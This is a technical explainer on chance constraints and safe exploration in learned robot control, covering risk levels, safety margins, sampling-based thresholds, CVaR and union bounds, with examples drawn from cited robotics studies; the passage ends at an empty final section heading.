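# Chance constraints and safe exploration in learned robot control

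## Chance constraints and exploration: the basic ideas

A chance constraint requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. In robotics the condition is usually that the robot hits nothing, and engineers use chance constraints to limit how often it may collide while gathering training data. They set the limit by choosing a risk level, which is the probability of failure they will allow.

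Nakka, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems*, simulated a 17 kg robot that moves in a plane using small thrusters, as a stand-in for a spacecraft. The robot had to get past a round obstacle 2.5 m in radius, with a wall to one side, and the friction was unknown to the planner. Friction was simulated as a drag proportional to speed, so it could be measured only while the robot was moving. But when the researchers planned a path as though their starting model were exact, the robot hit something in 699 of 1,000 runs.

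With too little data, the uncertainty about the friction can be so large that no path meets the limit on the probability of collision. The robot therefore first collected 40 data points in a small safe region around its starting position, and the planner then computed longer paths under that limit. People learn dangerous skills in much the same way. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes a novice pilot of a model helicopter who lifts off a little and lands again, staying low enough that switching off the motor does no harm.

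The robot's *state* is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment, here its position, its heading and how fast each is changing. A *dynamics model* predicts the next state from the current state and the command sent to the thrusters. Such a model can be incomplete for ordinary reasons. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot carrying a load whose mass distribution may be unknown. A *policy* is the rule that picks a command for each state. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods that improve a policy by trial and error, scoring each attempt with a reward or a cost. One attempt, from start to reset, is an *episode*.

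*Exploration* means acting to gain information, not only to do the task well. Nakka and colleagues computed two paths for the thruster robot. One saved fuel, and the other went through states where the friction model was least certain, which burned more fuel but produced more informative data. The distinction between exploring and doing the task is not sharp. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) call every interaction exploratory when the dynamics are uncertain, because nobody can fully predict what any action will do.

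The *safe set* is all states in which the robot breaks no safety condition. For the thruster robot, it consists of every position clear of the wall and the obstacle. Some hazards are hard to describe this way. A planetary rover at the bottom of a crater has hit nothing but may never get out, so Moldovan and Abbeel define safety by the probability that the robot can still return to where it started.

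### The constraint and its origin

For a whole episode, the chance constraint reads:

Pr(x_t ∈ F for every t = 1, …, T) ≥ 1 − δ

Here x_t is the state at step t, T is the number of steps in the episode, F is the safe set, and δ is the risk level. The constraint requires the robot to stay inside F throughout the episode with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, a robot may collide in up to 50 of every 1,000 episodes on average. The corresponding limit on a single step or a single constraint is ε, and δ and ε can differ greatly over a long episode.

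Most of the difficulty is in specifying the distribution behind Pr, which is a probability over everything the planner cannot foresee. *A Probabilistic Particle-Control Approximation of Chance-Constrained Stochastic Predictive Control* (Blackmore, Ono and colleagues, 2010) states the constraint in this whole-episode form and accounts for uncertainty about the starting state, disturbances such as wind, and model parameters. It assumes that the distributions for all of these are known, but a robot that is still learning its friction has only an estimate of the distribution.

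Brunke and colleagues describe three grades of safety, with chance constraints between hard and soft constraints. A hard constraint must always hold, while a chance constraint must hold with at least a required probability. A soft constraint only encourages safe behaviour, for instance by adding a penalty to the cost whenever the robot violates it. A chance constraint with a required probability of exactly 1 is the same as a hard constraint, and lowering that probability loosens it.

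Chance constraints came out of work on heating oil. In *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall that Charnes, Cooper and Symonds were building a model for Standard Oil of New Jersey to schedule the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil, for which demand depended on the weather. They first treated the problem as a game against nature, which meant preparing for the worst possible weather, but decided that this credited the weather with a "clairvoyant malevolence" it does not possess. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some weather would have made that impossible with the resources it had, and it had fallen short several times before. The planners needed a rule that would hold almost all of the time and a way to find the best plan that obeyed it. Charnes and Cooper (1959) set out the general method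 in *Chance-Constrained Programming* as a tool for planning over time under uncertainty.

Robot engineers ran into the same problem decades later. In robust control, engineers assume that disturbances stay within known bounds and plan for the worst case. Blackmore and colleagues argue that a probability distribution is often a better description of disturbances such as wind. The most common choice, the bell-shaped Gaussian, has no bounds. If a robot's position error follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the robot will drift more than 30 cm towards an obstacle about once in 740 times and more than 50 cm about once in 3.5 million, and no distance reduces the probability to zero. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) points out that because a robot cannot track its path perfectly, even a planned path that touches nothing carries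 some probability of collision. Luders and How (2011), in *Probabilistic Feasibility for Nonlinear Systems with Non-Gaussian Uncertainty using RRT*, add that when the uncertainty is large, there is often no path with guaranteed safety. Requiring zero risk would then leave the robot with no permitted motion.

### Specified, predicted and observed risk

Three different numbers are called risk, and they are easily confused. The specified risk level is the δ or ε that the engineer chooses. The predicted risk is a plan's collision probability under the robot's own model. The observed collision rate is the share of episodes in which the robot hit something.

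A chance constraint keeps a planner's predicted risk at or below a specified level but does not require the risk to reach that level. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues, 2023) attributes the overcautious behaviour of robots that move among people to this gap. Its method runs several planners in parallel with different risk limits, evaluates the risk of each resulting plan, and picks the least cautious one whose evaluated risk is acceptable. The predicted risk can also be higher than the true risk. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's small test worlds, a certain step would strand the robot 20% of the time. Their method, which replaces an intractable calculation with a deliberately pessimistic one, estimated the probability of failure at 40%.

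Whether the observed rate then matches the prediction depends largely on the model. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) presents a planner for aircraft and spacecraft that takes a model of the vehicle and its random disturbances as input. In the leading example, the passengers of a small automated aircraft will accept at most a 0.001% risk of entering a no-fly zone or a storm. The shortest path passes so close to both that a tiny disturbance could push the aircraft inside. The planner chooses a longer path that stays farther away, and it guarantees that the risk stays within the passengers' limit if the model is right.

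The thruster robot had to estimate its distribution from data, and it collided far more often than its risk level would suggest. Nakka and colleagues specified a risk level of 0.05, but in the first round of learning the robot collided in 227 of 1,000 runs along the information-gathering path. They explain that the learned friction model was still wrong, so the real motion departed from the predicted one. They add that the model could predict such large uncertainty that the thrusters reached their maximum force, leaving the controller unable to correct the unexpected motion. Part of the gap also arises because the 0.05 applies to each moment of a run, while the 227 counts whole runs. This makes the comparison less exact, but 0.05 was still not a good forecast of how often the robot would crash.

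### Safety during training and safety afterwards

A report of a collision rate also needs to include when in training it was measured. A policy that collides once in a thousand episodes at the end of training may have collided hundreds of times earlier, and a test of the finished policy would not reveal those collisions. Brunke and colleagues ask for safety both during learning, because crashes destroy hardware, and afterward, because people will work near the robot.

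Vignola and colleagues note that many methods for learning under constraints guarantee safety only once training has converged, and may violate the constraints before then. Such violations do no damage in a simulator, but Yang (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observes that many real problems have no simulator that is accurate enough. Simulators typically get unknown friction and unknown loads wrong.

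To be safe from the first episode, a robot has to begin with some knowledge. If every dynamics model is possible, any policy will crash under some model, so no one can certify even the first move. Vignola and colleagues gave a real remote-controlled race car this initial knowledge from a set of recorded drives, and the car then continued to learn on the track, where it had to reach a goal behind a barrier of tyres. Their method fits a collection of plausible models and accepts a policy only if it is safe under each of them. A comparison version that used only the average prediction lost more kinetic energy in hitting the tyres during training. The evidence is modest, with three repetitions of the experiment, and the constraint limits the expected energy lost in collisions per episode, not the probability of a collision. The guarantee also doesn't cover the collection of the recorded drives.

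### What a smaller or larger risk level costs

Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much less a robot learns when it is more cautious. They simulated a rover mapping a 2 km by 1 km area of Martian terrain for 15,000 time steps, and scored it by how much it reduced the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of its height map. They state each setting as a probability of being able to return, so 98% corresponds to a risk level of 2%. Entropy fell by 7,680 at a risk level of 2%, by 12,660 at 10%, and by 35,975 at 30%. Safe exploration was no longer possible at a risk level of zero.

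A small δ slows data collection and can stop it altogether. The robot then misses data that would have reduced its uncertainty and let it explore more of the space at the same risk level. Blackmore and colleagues use "conservatism" to mean that the true probability of failure is below the permitted one, and they warn that too much of it leads to needlessly inefficient plans or to no plan at all.

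Allowing more risk also makes it more likely that robots will break or get stranded. The simulated rover gathered nearly five times as much information at a setting of 30% as at 2%, but few owners of a single rover would accept a 30% probability of losing it. More risk also doesn't always produce more data. With no safety constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and achieved a reduction of only 3,214, less than half that of the most cautious workable setting. These figures all come from one stretch of terrain, so the exact ratios mean little. The finding that removing the constraint can reduce the information gathered is probably more general, since a robot that cannot move cannot keep exploring.

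The collision rate depends on other choices as much as on δ. Moldovan and Abbeel also ran their rover with a cruder constraint, which used only the average of the possible models. At a nominal risk level of 2%, this version did as poorly as having no constraint. With the thruster robot's risk level held at 0.05, there were 227 first-round collisions per 1,000 runs when the planner sought information and 51 when it only saved fuel. After fifteen rounds of data, the counts fell to 107 and 38.

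Those counts are for runs without a safety filter, a component that checks each command and changes any that would take the robot out of the safe set. With a filter added, Nakka and colleagues show 20 exploratory runs that avoid the obstacles. Twenty runs are too few to establish a low collision rate, because a robot that collided in one run out of ten would still complete 20 runs without a collision about 12% of the time.

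## How a risk level is turned into a safety margin

A planner compares many candidate paths, and calculating the exact probability of collision for each is usually too slow. Most planners therefore convert the risk level into a distance, then treat the robot's position as exact and keep it at least that far from every obstacle.

### From a probability to a distance

The simplest obstacle is a flat wall. Let a be a vector of length 1 that points at the wall, and let b be minus the distance from the origin to the wall. Then aᵀx + b measures how far the robot has gone past the wall, and it is negative while the robot is clear. If the wall is 3 m ahead and the robot has moved 2 m towards it, the value is 2 − 3 = −1. The chance constraint for a single moment is:

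Pr(aᵀx + b ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

The uncertain position x has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of the error in each direction and how those errors vary together. Only movement towards or away from the wall changes aᵀx + b, so the problem reduces to this one random number, which has mean aᵀμ + b and standard deviation σ = √(aᵀΣa).

Suppose first that this number follows a Gaussian distribution. Write Φ(s) for the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most s. The robot is then clear of the wall with probability Φ(−(aᵀμ + b)/σ). For that to be at least 1 − ε, the mean position has to be at least Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) standard deviations short of the wall:

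aᵀμ + b + k(ε)·σ ≤ 0, where k(ε) = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)

No probability remains in this constraint, and an ordinary planner can handle it. The term k(ε)·σ is the safety margin.

*Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this margin to steer drones around moving obstacles. The obstacles are round, so the method replaces each one with a flat wall touching the side that faces the drone. Because the whole obstacle lies behind the wall, this can overstate the probability of a collision but never understate it.

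The Gaussian assumption may be wrong, and there is a margin that does without it. Cantelli's inequality states that a random variable with standard deviation σ exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most σ²/(σ² + t²), whatever the shape of its distribution. Let t be the distance from the mean position to the wall. Requiring σ²/(σ² + t²) ≤ ε and solving for t gives t ≥ σ·√((1 − ε)/ε). *Robust Chance Constrained Complex Zero-Sum Games* (2026) derives its constraint by the same steps. The result has the same form as before, with a different multiplier:

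k(ε) = √((1 − ε)/ε)

Nakka and colleagues used this distribution-free margin for the thruster robot. The table below compares the two margins for a position error with σ = 0.1 m. The last column applies Cantelli's inequality to a robot that keeps only the Gaussian margin.

| ε | Gaussian margin | Distribution-free margin | Worst collision probability at the Gaussian margin, over all distributions |
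|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.16 m | 0.44 m | 27% |
| 0.01 | 0.23 m | 0.99 m | 16% |
| 0.001 | 0.31 m | 3.16 m | 9% |

The 27% is reached if the robot drifts 0.16 m towards the wall 27% of the time and 0.06 m away from it otherwise, which also gives a standard deviation of 0.1 m. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, warns that distributions with the same mean and covariance can have dramatically different shapes. Few real errors are as lopsided as this one, but a wheel that grips on most surfaces and slips on a few could produce something similar.

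The distribution-free margin is much larger than necessary when the errors really are Gaussian. A robot that keeps 0.44 m away would cross the line about 6.5 times in a million, when the engineer would have accepted 50,000. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Flexibility Planning for Integrated Energy System* (2021) puts the ratio between the two multipliers at 2 to 5, which matches the first two rows of the table, but at ε = 0.001 the ratio is 10. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 8 cm to the Gaussian margin and more than 2 m to the distribution-free one, so the choice between them matters most at the low risk levels that an owner of expensive hardware would want.

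Neither margin helps if μ or σ is wrong, and engineers often have to estimate both from samples, as *Data-Driven Moment-Based Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2021) notes. In learned control, μ and σ come from the dynamics model. The thruster robot was using the distribution-free margin when it had its 227 first-round collisions.

### When the margins fill the corridor

A robot 0.5 m wide on the centre line of a corridor 1.2 m wide has 0.35 m to spare on each side. If σ is again 0.1 m and ε applies to each wall separately, all three Gaussian margins fit. The distribution-free margin does not fit even at ε = 0.05, where it needs 0.44 m per side and therefore a corridor 1.37 m wide. The corridor would have to be 2.49 m wide at ε = 0.01 and 6.82 m wide at ε = 0.001.

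Optimisers call such a problem *infeasible* because no path satisfies every constraint, so the solver returns nothing. The corridor can still be safe. If the errors are Gaussian, a robot on the centre line has a probability of about 0.0005 of touching a wall at any moment. *Online Mapping and Motion Planning under Uncertainty for Safe Navigation* (2020) describes the same failure in tight openings and narrow passages, where overcautious constraints can make a planner miss a path that exists.

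An engineer can reopen the corridor by raising ε to about 0.076, or by keeping ε at 0.05 and reducing the uncertainty. The distribution-free margin is then 4.36σ, so it fits into 0.35 m once σ falls to 0.08 m. A better position sensor or a better model of how the robot moves could achieve that. Over fifteen rounds of learning, the variance that Nakka and colleagues' model predicted for the end of the information-gathering path fell from 104.11 to 61.46. If the variance fell equally in all directions, the margin there shrank by about 23% at the same risk level.

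Looking further ahead increases the required clearance. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) notes that prediction uncertainty compounds over the planning horizon, until the clearance can exceed the width of the road. Suppose each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 cm. After 16 steps, σ is 8 cm and the robot still fits in the corridor, but at step 17 the planner finds no solution. A new position measurement along the way would reduce σ again. *Online Mapping and Motion Planning* notes that most robots continually estimate their own state, which keeps its uncertainty bounded.

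Some of the lost space comes from how planners combine constraints. Nakka and colleagues divide the risk limit equally among the constraints, so a 5% limit on touching either wall becomes 2.5% per wall. The distribution-free margin then rises to 0.62 m, and the corridor must be 1.75 m wide. Chebyshev's inequality, the two-sided relative of Cantelli's, covers both walls at once for a robot on the centre line. It requires only 0.45 m per side and a corridor of 1.39 m. Dividing a limit between the steps of an episode wastes space for similar reasons.

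A robot still needs to do something when the solver finds no path. Nakka and colleagues collected more data in a region they knew to be safe, and they also let the planner miss its goal by some distance, which relaxes the task but not the safety constraint. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) relaxes the safety constraint by letits controller accept some risk at each step, with a penalty and up to a cap. This keeps the vehicle moving, but the cap then replaces the original constraint as the limit.

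### Setting the limit by simulation

Both margin formulas reduce the uncertainty to a single number, σ, but some methods use a set of outcomes instead. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) sets its margin by conformal prediction, which ranks the errors of earlier predictions and selects a high one. With 99 earlier runs and a risk level of 0.05, the standard rule picks the 95th smallest error. The planner then enlarges every obstacle and shrinks the goal region by that distance. This method doesn't require choosing a distribution, but the next run must resemble the earlier ones, which may not be true when a robot deliberately explores new places.

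A more general approach uses no margin. The planner simulates a candidate path many times, each time with a different draw of the disturbances and obstacle motions, and calculates the fraction of simulations with a collision anywhere along the path. This fraction estimates the risk of the whole path, so it can be compared directly with δ, without dividing δ among time steps. The method works with any distribution a computer can sample from.

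With δ = 0.05 and 100 simulations, the obvious rule is to accept a path with at most five collisions. But a path whose true collision probability is just over 5% would pass that test about 62% of the time. Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *CC-VPSTO*, correct for this with a second number, β, the highest acceptable probability that a path over the limit passes the test. The confidence in the test is then 1 − β. They set the permitted number of collisions to the largest k for which:

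Σ C(N, i)·δ^i·(1 − δ)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i = 0, …, k

N is the number of simulations, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer collisions when the path collides in each simulation with probability δ. With δ = β = 0.05, a path passes if it collides in at most 1 of 100 simulations or 38 of 1,000. Lower risk levels require more simulations, and even a path with no simulated collisions needs 59 simulations to pass at δ = 0.05, 299 at δ = 0.01 and 2,995 at δ = 0.001.

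The planner describes a path by a few via-points, which are positions the robot must pass through, and fits a smooth motion to them. It draws a batch of candidate paths, simulates each against the same N outcomes, and draws the next batch closer to those that scored best. A candidate that exceeds the collision limit receives a penalty so large that any path within the limit scores better.

In the first test, a simulated disc-shaped robot had to pass one obstacle whose position followed a Gaussian distribution. Brudermüller and colleagues computed 100,000 plans for each setting and checked every plan against 10,000 new obstacle positions. With the collision probability limited to δ = 0.05, the average was 2.2% for plans made with 100 simulations and 3.9% for plans made with 1,000, so the extra simulations let the robot use more of the risk it was allowed. In both cases, about 5% of the plans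 exceeded the limit, which is the intended share for β = 0.05.

In other settings that share reached 7.5%. The formula for k assumes that the path was chosen without looking at the simulations, but the optimiser picks a path because it did well in them, partly through luck. Brudermüller and colleagues therefore call the method a heuristic in general. Testing the finished path on new simulations restores the guarantee for that one test, but repeated attempts weaken it. If a planner submits ten paths that are all just over the risk limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

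The *scenario approach*, which Calafiore and Campi developed in the 2000s, does account for the optimiser's choice. It draws N outcomes, called scenarios, and finds the cheapest plan that satisfies the constraint in every one. Suppose the problem is convex, meaning roughly that any blend of two permitted plans is also permitted, and the plan has d adjustable numbers. Then the probability that the plan's true risk exceeds ε is at most:

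Σ C(N, i)·ε^i·(1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, d − 1

This is the same sum as before, except that the number of permitted collisions is replaced by how many numbers in the plan the optimiser can adjust. With more numbers to adjust, the optimiser can fit the particular scenarios it drew more closely, so it needs more of them. At ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, a plan with one adjustable number needs 59 scenarios and a plan with ten needs 311. The scenarios can be recorded observations, which removes the need for a model of the uncertainty.

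Collision avoidance is rarely a convex problem, because a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but a path averaged from the two may hit it. Brudermüller and colleagues add that scenario methods usually require far more samples than tests show to be necessary. They also derived a collision threshold for their own obstacle problem that holds for all paths at once, however the optimiser chooses among them. With 1,000 simulations and a risk level of δ = 0.25, this threshold allows 9 collisions, while the simpler formula allows 227. At the lower risk levels they tried, the method gave no usable threshold. A guarantee this strict would have stopped the robot from moving at any risk level an owner is likely to choose.

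The planner is meant to keep replanning as obstacles move. In three simulated arenas with four or five randomly moving obstacles, it replanned four times a second and planned 5 seconds ahead. Across 1,000 runs in each arena, the robot had no collisions at values of δ up to 0.05. In the hardest arena, half the runs ended in a collision at δ = 0.8, as did half the runs of a planner that used only the average predicted motion of each obstacle. The observed collision rates were below δ because each plan covers 5 seconds, but the robot follows it for only a fraction of a second before making a better-informed one.

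Brudermüller and colleagues also ran the planner on a Franka Emika robot arm, which had to cross a conveyor belt while a box on the belt kept reversing direction at random. The planner could replan three times a second with 100 simulations per plan. Across 70 runs at different risk levels, the arm generally moved faster and hit the box more often as δ rose, though collisions stayed rare even at very high δ. It hit the box less often at δ = 0.2 than at 0.1, which the researchers attributed to the small number of runs. The planner was given the exact rule that drove the belt and did not account for errors in measuring the box's position, so the experiment is evidence that the method is fast enough for real hardware but does not test what happens when the simulated outcomes come from the wrong distribution.

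### How bad a violation is

A chance constraint limits how often a robot collides but not how hard. Zhang and colleagues call this "tail-blindness", since a small overstep and a catastrophic crash count the same. The usual alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in a stated share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. To estimate it from simulations, a planner sorts the losses and averages that share. Some authors state the remaining share instead, so a CVaR "at level 0.9" is the average of the worst 10%.

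Here are three invented plans, each simulated 100 times. The loss is the speed at impact, or zero if the robot touches nothing.

| Plan | Collisions in 100 simulations | Collision rate | CVaR of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 at 0.1 m/s | 4% | 0.08 m/s |
| B | 2 at 2 m/s | 2% | 0.8 m/s |
| C | 6 at 0.05 m/s | 6% | 0.05 m/s |

The worst five outcomes for plan A are four contacts and one run without contact, so its CVaR is 0.4/5 = 0.08 m/s. Plans A and B satisfy a chance constraint of 0.05 applied directly to these rates, but C does not. A CVaR limit of 0.1 m/s instead allows A and C and rules out B, the only plan likely to break anything. The CVaR limit therefore looks better for a robot that has to get through training without breaking.

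The objection has merit, but CVaR needs a scale of severity, and the choice of scale can determine the result. Plan B is ten times worse than plan A if severity is measured by speed, but 200 times worse if it is measured by kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed. Zhang and colleagues score a collision by how deeply the simulated drone and obstacle overlap, using a weighted sum of the depth and its square, with weights the designer picks. Overlap is easy to compute, but it is a poor measure of damage because a real drone stops or breaks at first contact, and the depth of overlap does not show how fast the drone was going.

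CVaR adds little unless collisions are scored by severity. Brudermüller and colleagues show that if every collision counts as 1, a CVaR limit is a chance constraint with a smaller risk level. In one comparison, they limited the average over the worst 20% of cases to 0.6, which is the same as limiting the probability of collision to 12%.

CVaR also needs more data from the tail. In the table, it is calculated from the worst five of the 100 simulations. If one of plan B's two crashes had happened at 4 m/s instead of 2, its CVaR would have risen from 0.8 to 1.2 m/s, while its collision rate would have stayed at 2%. With a share of 0.1% and 1,000 simulations, the estimate would depend on a single outcome. A robot in training has few severe crashes to learn from, and its owner wants to avoid more.

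Experiments have not settled which measure is better. Zhang and colleagues simulated drones among 20 moving obstacles, with 50 trials per method. On average, 99.6% of the drones survived with CVaR and 98.1% with the chance constraint. The researchers attribute the gap to the flat walls that stand in for round obstacles in the chance-constrained version. That explanation is doubtful, because the flat walls exaggerate the risk and should have made the drones more careful. The CVaR drones also used 27% more energy on avoidance, so they may have been running at a more cautious setting. In a separate test, computing CVaR over the worst 10% of cases instead of the worst 90% raised average survival from 94.8% to 97.6% and increased energy use by 71%.

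A fairer comparison adjusts both rules until they produce the same observed rate of violations. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) does this for sequential decisions outside robotics, such as treating sepsis or maintaining equipment. At the same nominal tolerance, CVaR looked much stricter. In one setting, it allowed no strategy until the tolerance reached 0.30, compared with 0.13 for the chance constraint. When both rules were matched at a 15% violation rate, they fell equally far short of the best achievable result in the sepsis test, and CVaR came 4.9 percentage points closer to it than the chance constraint did in the maintenance test. Much of CVaR's reputation for caution may therefore come from comparing the rules at the same nominal tolerance, where they permit different amounts of risk.

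## How risk adds up over steps, episodes and a whole training run

The margin formulas use a risk level for a single step, but a robot's owner wants to know whether it will stay safe for an episode or a whole training run. A risk level of 0.05 permits very different amounts of damage depending on whether it applies to a step, an episode or the whole run.

If a robot has a 0.05 probability of a violation at every step, and the steps are independent, it completes a 100-step episode without a violation with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the 0.05 applies to each episode instead, a training run of 1,000 independent episodes will contain 50 with violations on average, and the probability of having none is about 5 in 10²³. For a 90% chance of no violations in the whole run, the per-episode probability δ must satisfy (1 − δ)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.9, which gives about 0.0001.

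Many planners limit only the risk at each step. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the typical guarantee of chance-constrained planners that replan as they go. The thruster robot's limit of 0.05 also applied to each moment separately, so the robot could stay within it and still collide in nearly every run.

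### Joint constraints and the union bound

The constraint on a whole episode is a *joint chance constraint* because it covers several conditions at once. The probability that any of them fails is hard to calculate because the robot's position at one step depends on its position at earlier steps. If the state has four numbers and the episode has 100 steps, the calculation is an integral over 400 dimensions. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (Frey, Steiner and How, 2020) points out that the computation needed for such integrals grows exponentially with the dimension.

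Most planners use the *union bound* instead, also called Boole's inequality:

Pr(violation at any step) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T

If ε_t is the probability of a violation at step t, the sum of ε_t over an episode is an upper bound on the probability of any violation in that episode, whether or not the steps are independent. The bound can be too high because it counts an episode with violations at two steps twice. If the planner keeps the sum at or below δ, the whole episode satisfies its constraint, and each step has its own limit, which a margin formula can turn into a safety margin.

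The simplest choice is to give every step the same share, δ/T. Dividing 0.05 over 100 steps gives 0.0005 per step, and dividing it over all 100,000 steps of the training run gives 0.0000005. The table shows how this changes the margins from the previous section, again with σ = 0.1 m. The expected failures are calculated assuming that steps are independent and that the robot uses its full limit at every step.

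| What the 0.05 covers | Limit per step | Failed episodes expected in 1,000 | Gaussian margin | Distribution-free margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | 0.05 | 994 | 0.16 m | 0.44 m |
| Each episode | 0.0005 | 49 | 0.33 m | 4.5 m |
| The whole run | 0.0000005 | 0.05 | 0.49 m | 141 m |

With Gaussian errors, protecting the whole run takes only three times the margin that protects a single step. The distribution-free margin grows roughly with 1/√ε and reaches 141 m for the whole run, which is more clearance than any building has. An engineer who wants to limit risk over the whole run therefore has to know something about the error distribution, particularly how likely very large errors are, and those are the hardest to observe.

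The middle row has 49 failures, not 50, because a few episodes contain more than one violation. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), an overview of chance-constrained optimisation, notes that the union bound can be too cautious even when the constraints are independent and the planner divides the risk optimally. This excess caution is small at low risk levels, but at δ = 0.5 the same equal division would produce a true failure probability of only 39%.

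### Dividing the risk unequally

Dividing the allowed risk equally among steps wastes some of it on steps where the robot is nowhere near an obstacle. In 2008, Ono and Williams proposed *risk allocation*, which lets the planner choose how much risk to assign to each step. Ono and colleagues explain it with a racing driver who must keep the probability of hitting a wall during the race below 0.1%. Driving close to the wall shortens the path at a corner but gains nothing on a straight, so a good driver keeps a thin margin at the corner and a wide one elsewhere.

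Suppose a robot passes a shelf during an episode of 100 steps, with Gaussian errors of σ = 0.1 m and a limit of δ = 0.05 on the probability of contact over the whole episode. For 90 steps it has 0.5 m to spare, and for the other 10 it needs to pass as close to the shelf as the constraint permits. Dividing δ equally among the steps would require a margin of 0.33 m at those 10 steps. But at 0.5 m the probability of contact is only about 0.0000003 per step, so the 90 easy steps together use less than 0.00003 of the 0.05. The 10 close steps can divide the rest, about 0.005 each, which reduces their margin to 0.26 m without changing the limit for the episode.

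With the distribution-free margin, the same 90 steps would exceed the limit on their own, because Cantelli's inequality only guarantees that each step's risk is at most 0.038. But if those 90 steps were 10 m from the shelf, reallocating risk would cut the margin at the close steps from 4.5 m to 1.6 m.

In a real problem, the path and the share of risk given to each constraint depend on each other. Ono and Williams's original method plans a path, moves risk between the constraints, and plans again. Blackmore and Ono later optimised the path and the shares together.

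Ono and colleagues tested how much this helps on a simulated vehicle that had to get past a box in ten steps. The box was in a different place in each of 100 trials, and the risk limit was 0.01. The average probability of failure was 0.0096 with optimised shares and 0.00022 with equal shares, which is about 98% below the limit. Optimising the shares made the quantity being minimised 8% lower on average, but computing a path took 55 seconds rather than 0.4. A third planner used 100 sampled outcomes in place of the union bound and had an average failure probability of 0.124, twelve times the limit.

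These are predicted risks, since the simulations used the same model of the disturbances as the planner. Within that model, the planner's failure rate was close to the set limit over a wide range of limits. In another test, limits of 10%, 0.1% and 0.001% gave failure rates of 9.53%, 0.0964% and 0.00095%.

### Correlated errors and the time between checks

The union bound is exact if a violation at one step rules out violations at all the others. If violations always occur at all N steps together, the true probability is only δ/N. Ono and colleagues argue that most practical problems are closer to the exact case, because hitting an obstacle at one step does not usually imply hitting it at others. That is reasonable for the ten long steps in their test but much less so for short steps, because a robot that has drifted 20 cm off course will probably still be off course a tenth of a second later.

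Checking less often reduces the double counting but misses collisions between the checks. A robot moving at 2 m/s with a check every half-second travels 1 m between checks, so its path could cross a box 0.6 m wide without a check falling inside the box. Ono and colleagues show a path that appears to cut across an obstacle for this reason, and they suggest tightening the constraints at each step to prevent it.

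Random drift between checks also matters, even when the planned path is clear of obstacles. Suppose a robot drives parallel to a wall while many small, independent pushes move it sideways. By the end of the drive, its sideways error has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the wall is far enough away that the probability of being past it at that moment is 5%. The probability of having crossed it at some point is exactly twice that, or 10%. Once the robot reaches the wall's position, later pushes are as likely to carry it back as farther over, so half the paths that cross end up on the safe side. This is called the *reflection principle*. The table compares the 10% with what a planner would calculate from different numbers of evenly spaced checks.

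| Checks during the drive | Union-bound sum | Probability of being past the wall at a check | Probability of crossing at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 18% | about 7% | 10% |
| 100 | 159% | about 9% | 10% |

More checks bring the true probability at the checks closer to 10%, but the union bound's sum keeps growing until it exceeds 100%. Shortening the time step alone can therefore take the planner from too risky to too conservative.

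Frey and colleagues measured how much the union bound overcounts risk for a simulated car driving for 2.5 seconds among randomly placed obstacles. Across 50 scenarios with risk-limited plans, the collision risk averaged 3.2% in simulation, while the union bound averaged about 52%. A planner relying on the union bound would have rejected many plans whose risk was well within a 10% limit.

Their alternative counts only the probability that newly enters an obstacle during each interval. It overestimated the risk by 0.6 percentage points on average and took 0.3 seconds, compared with 39 seconds for 1,000 simulated drives. But it is not a strict upper bound in practice, since its estimate fell more than 5% below the simulated risk in 14% of the scenarios.

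Patil and Tanaka (2022), in *Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, keep a strict bound for a simpler kind of robot, which follows its planned path without correcting its errors. An earlier method doubled the risk at the end of each interval, as the reflection principle suggests, and added up the results. This covers every moment but counts much of the risk repeatedly. Patil and Tanaka calculate the risk within each interval exactly, using the errors at both its ends, and then apply Hunter's inequality:

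Pr(any E_j) ≤ Σ Pr(E_j) − Σ Pr(E_j and E_{j+1})

E_j is the event that the robot crosses the wall during interval j. Adding the probabilities of these events counts some crossings more than once, because a robot that is past the wall in one interval is often still past it in the next. Subtracting the overlap between neighbouring intervals removes much of this double counting. In an example with a ground robot, the resulting bounds were tighter than the ordinary union bound and much faster to compute than a simulation.

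### Closing the gap between allowed and actual risk

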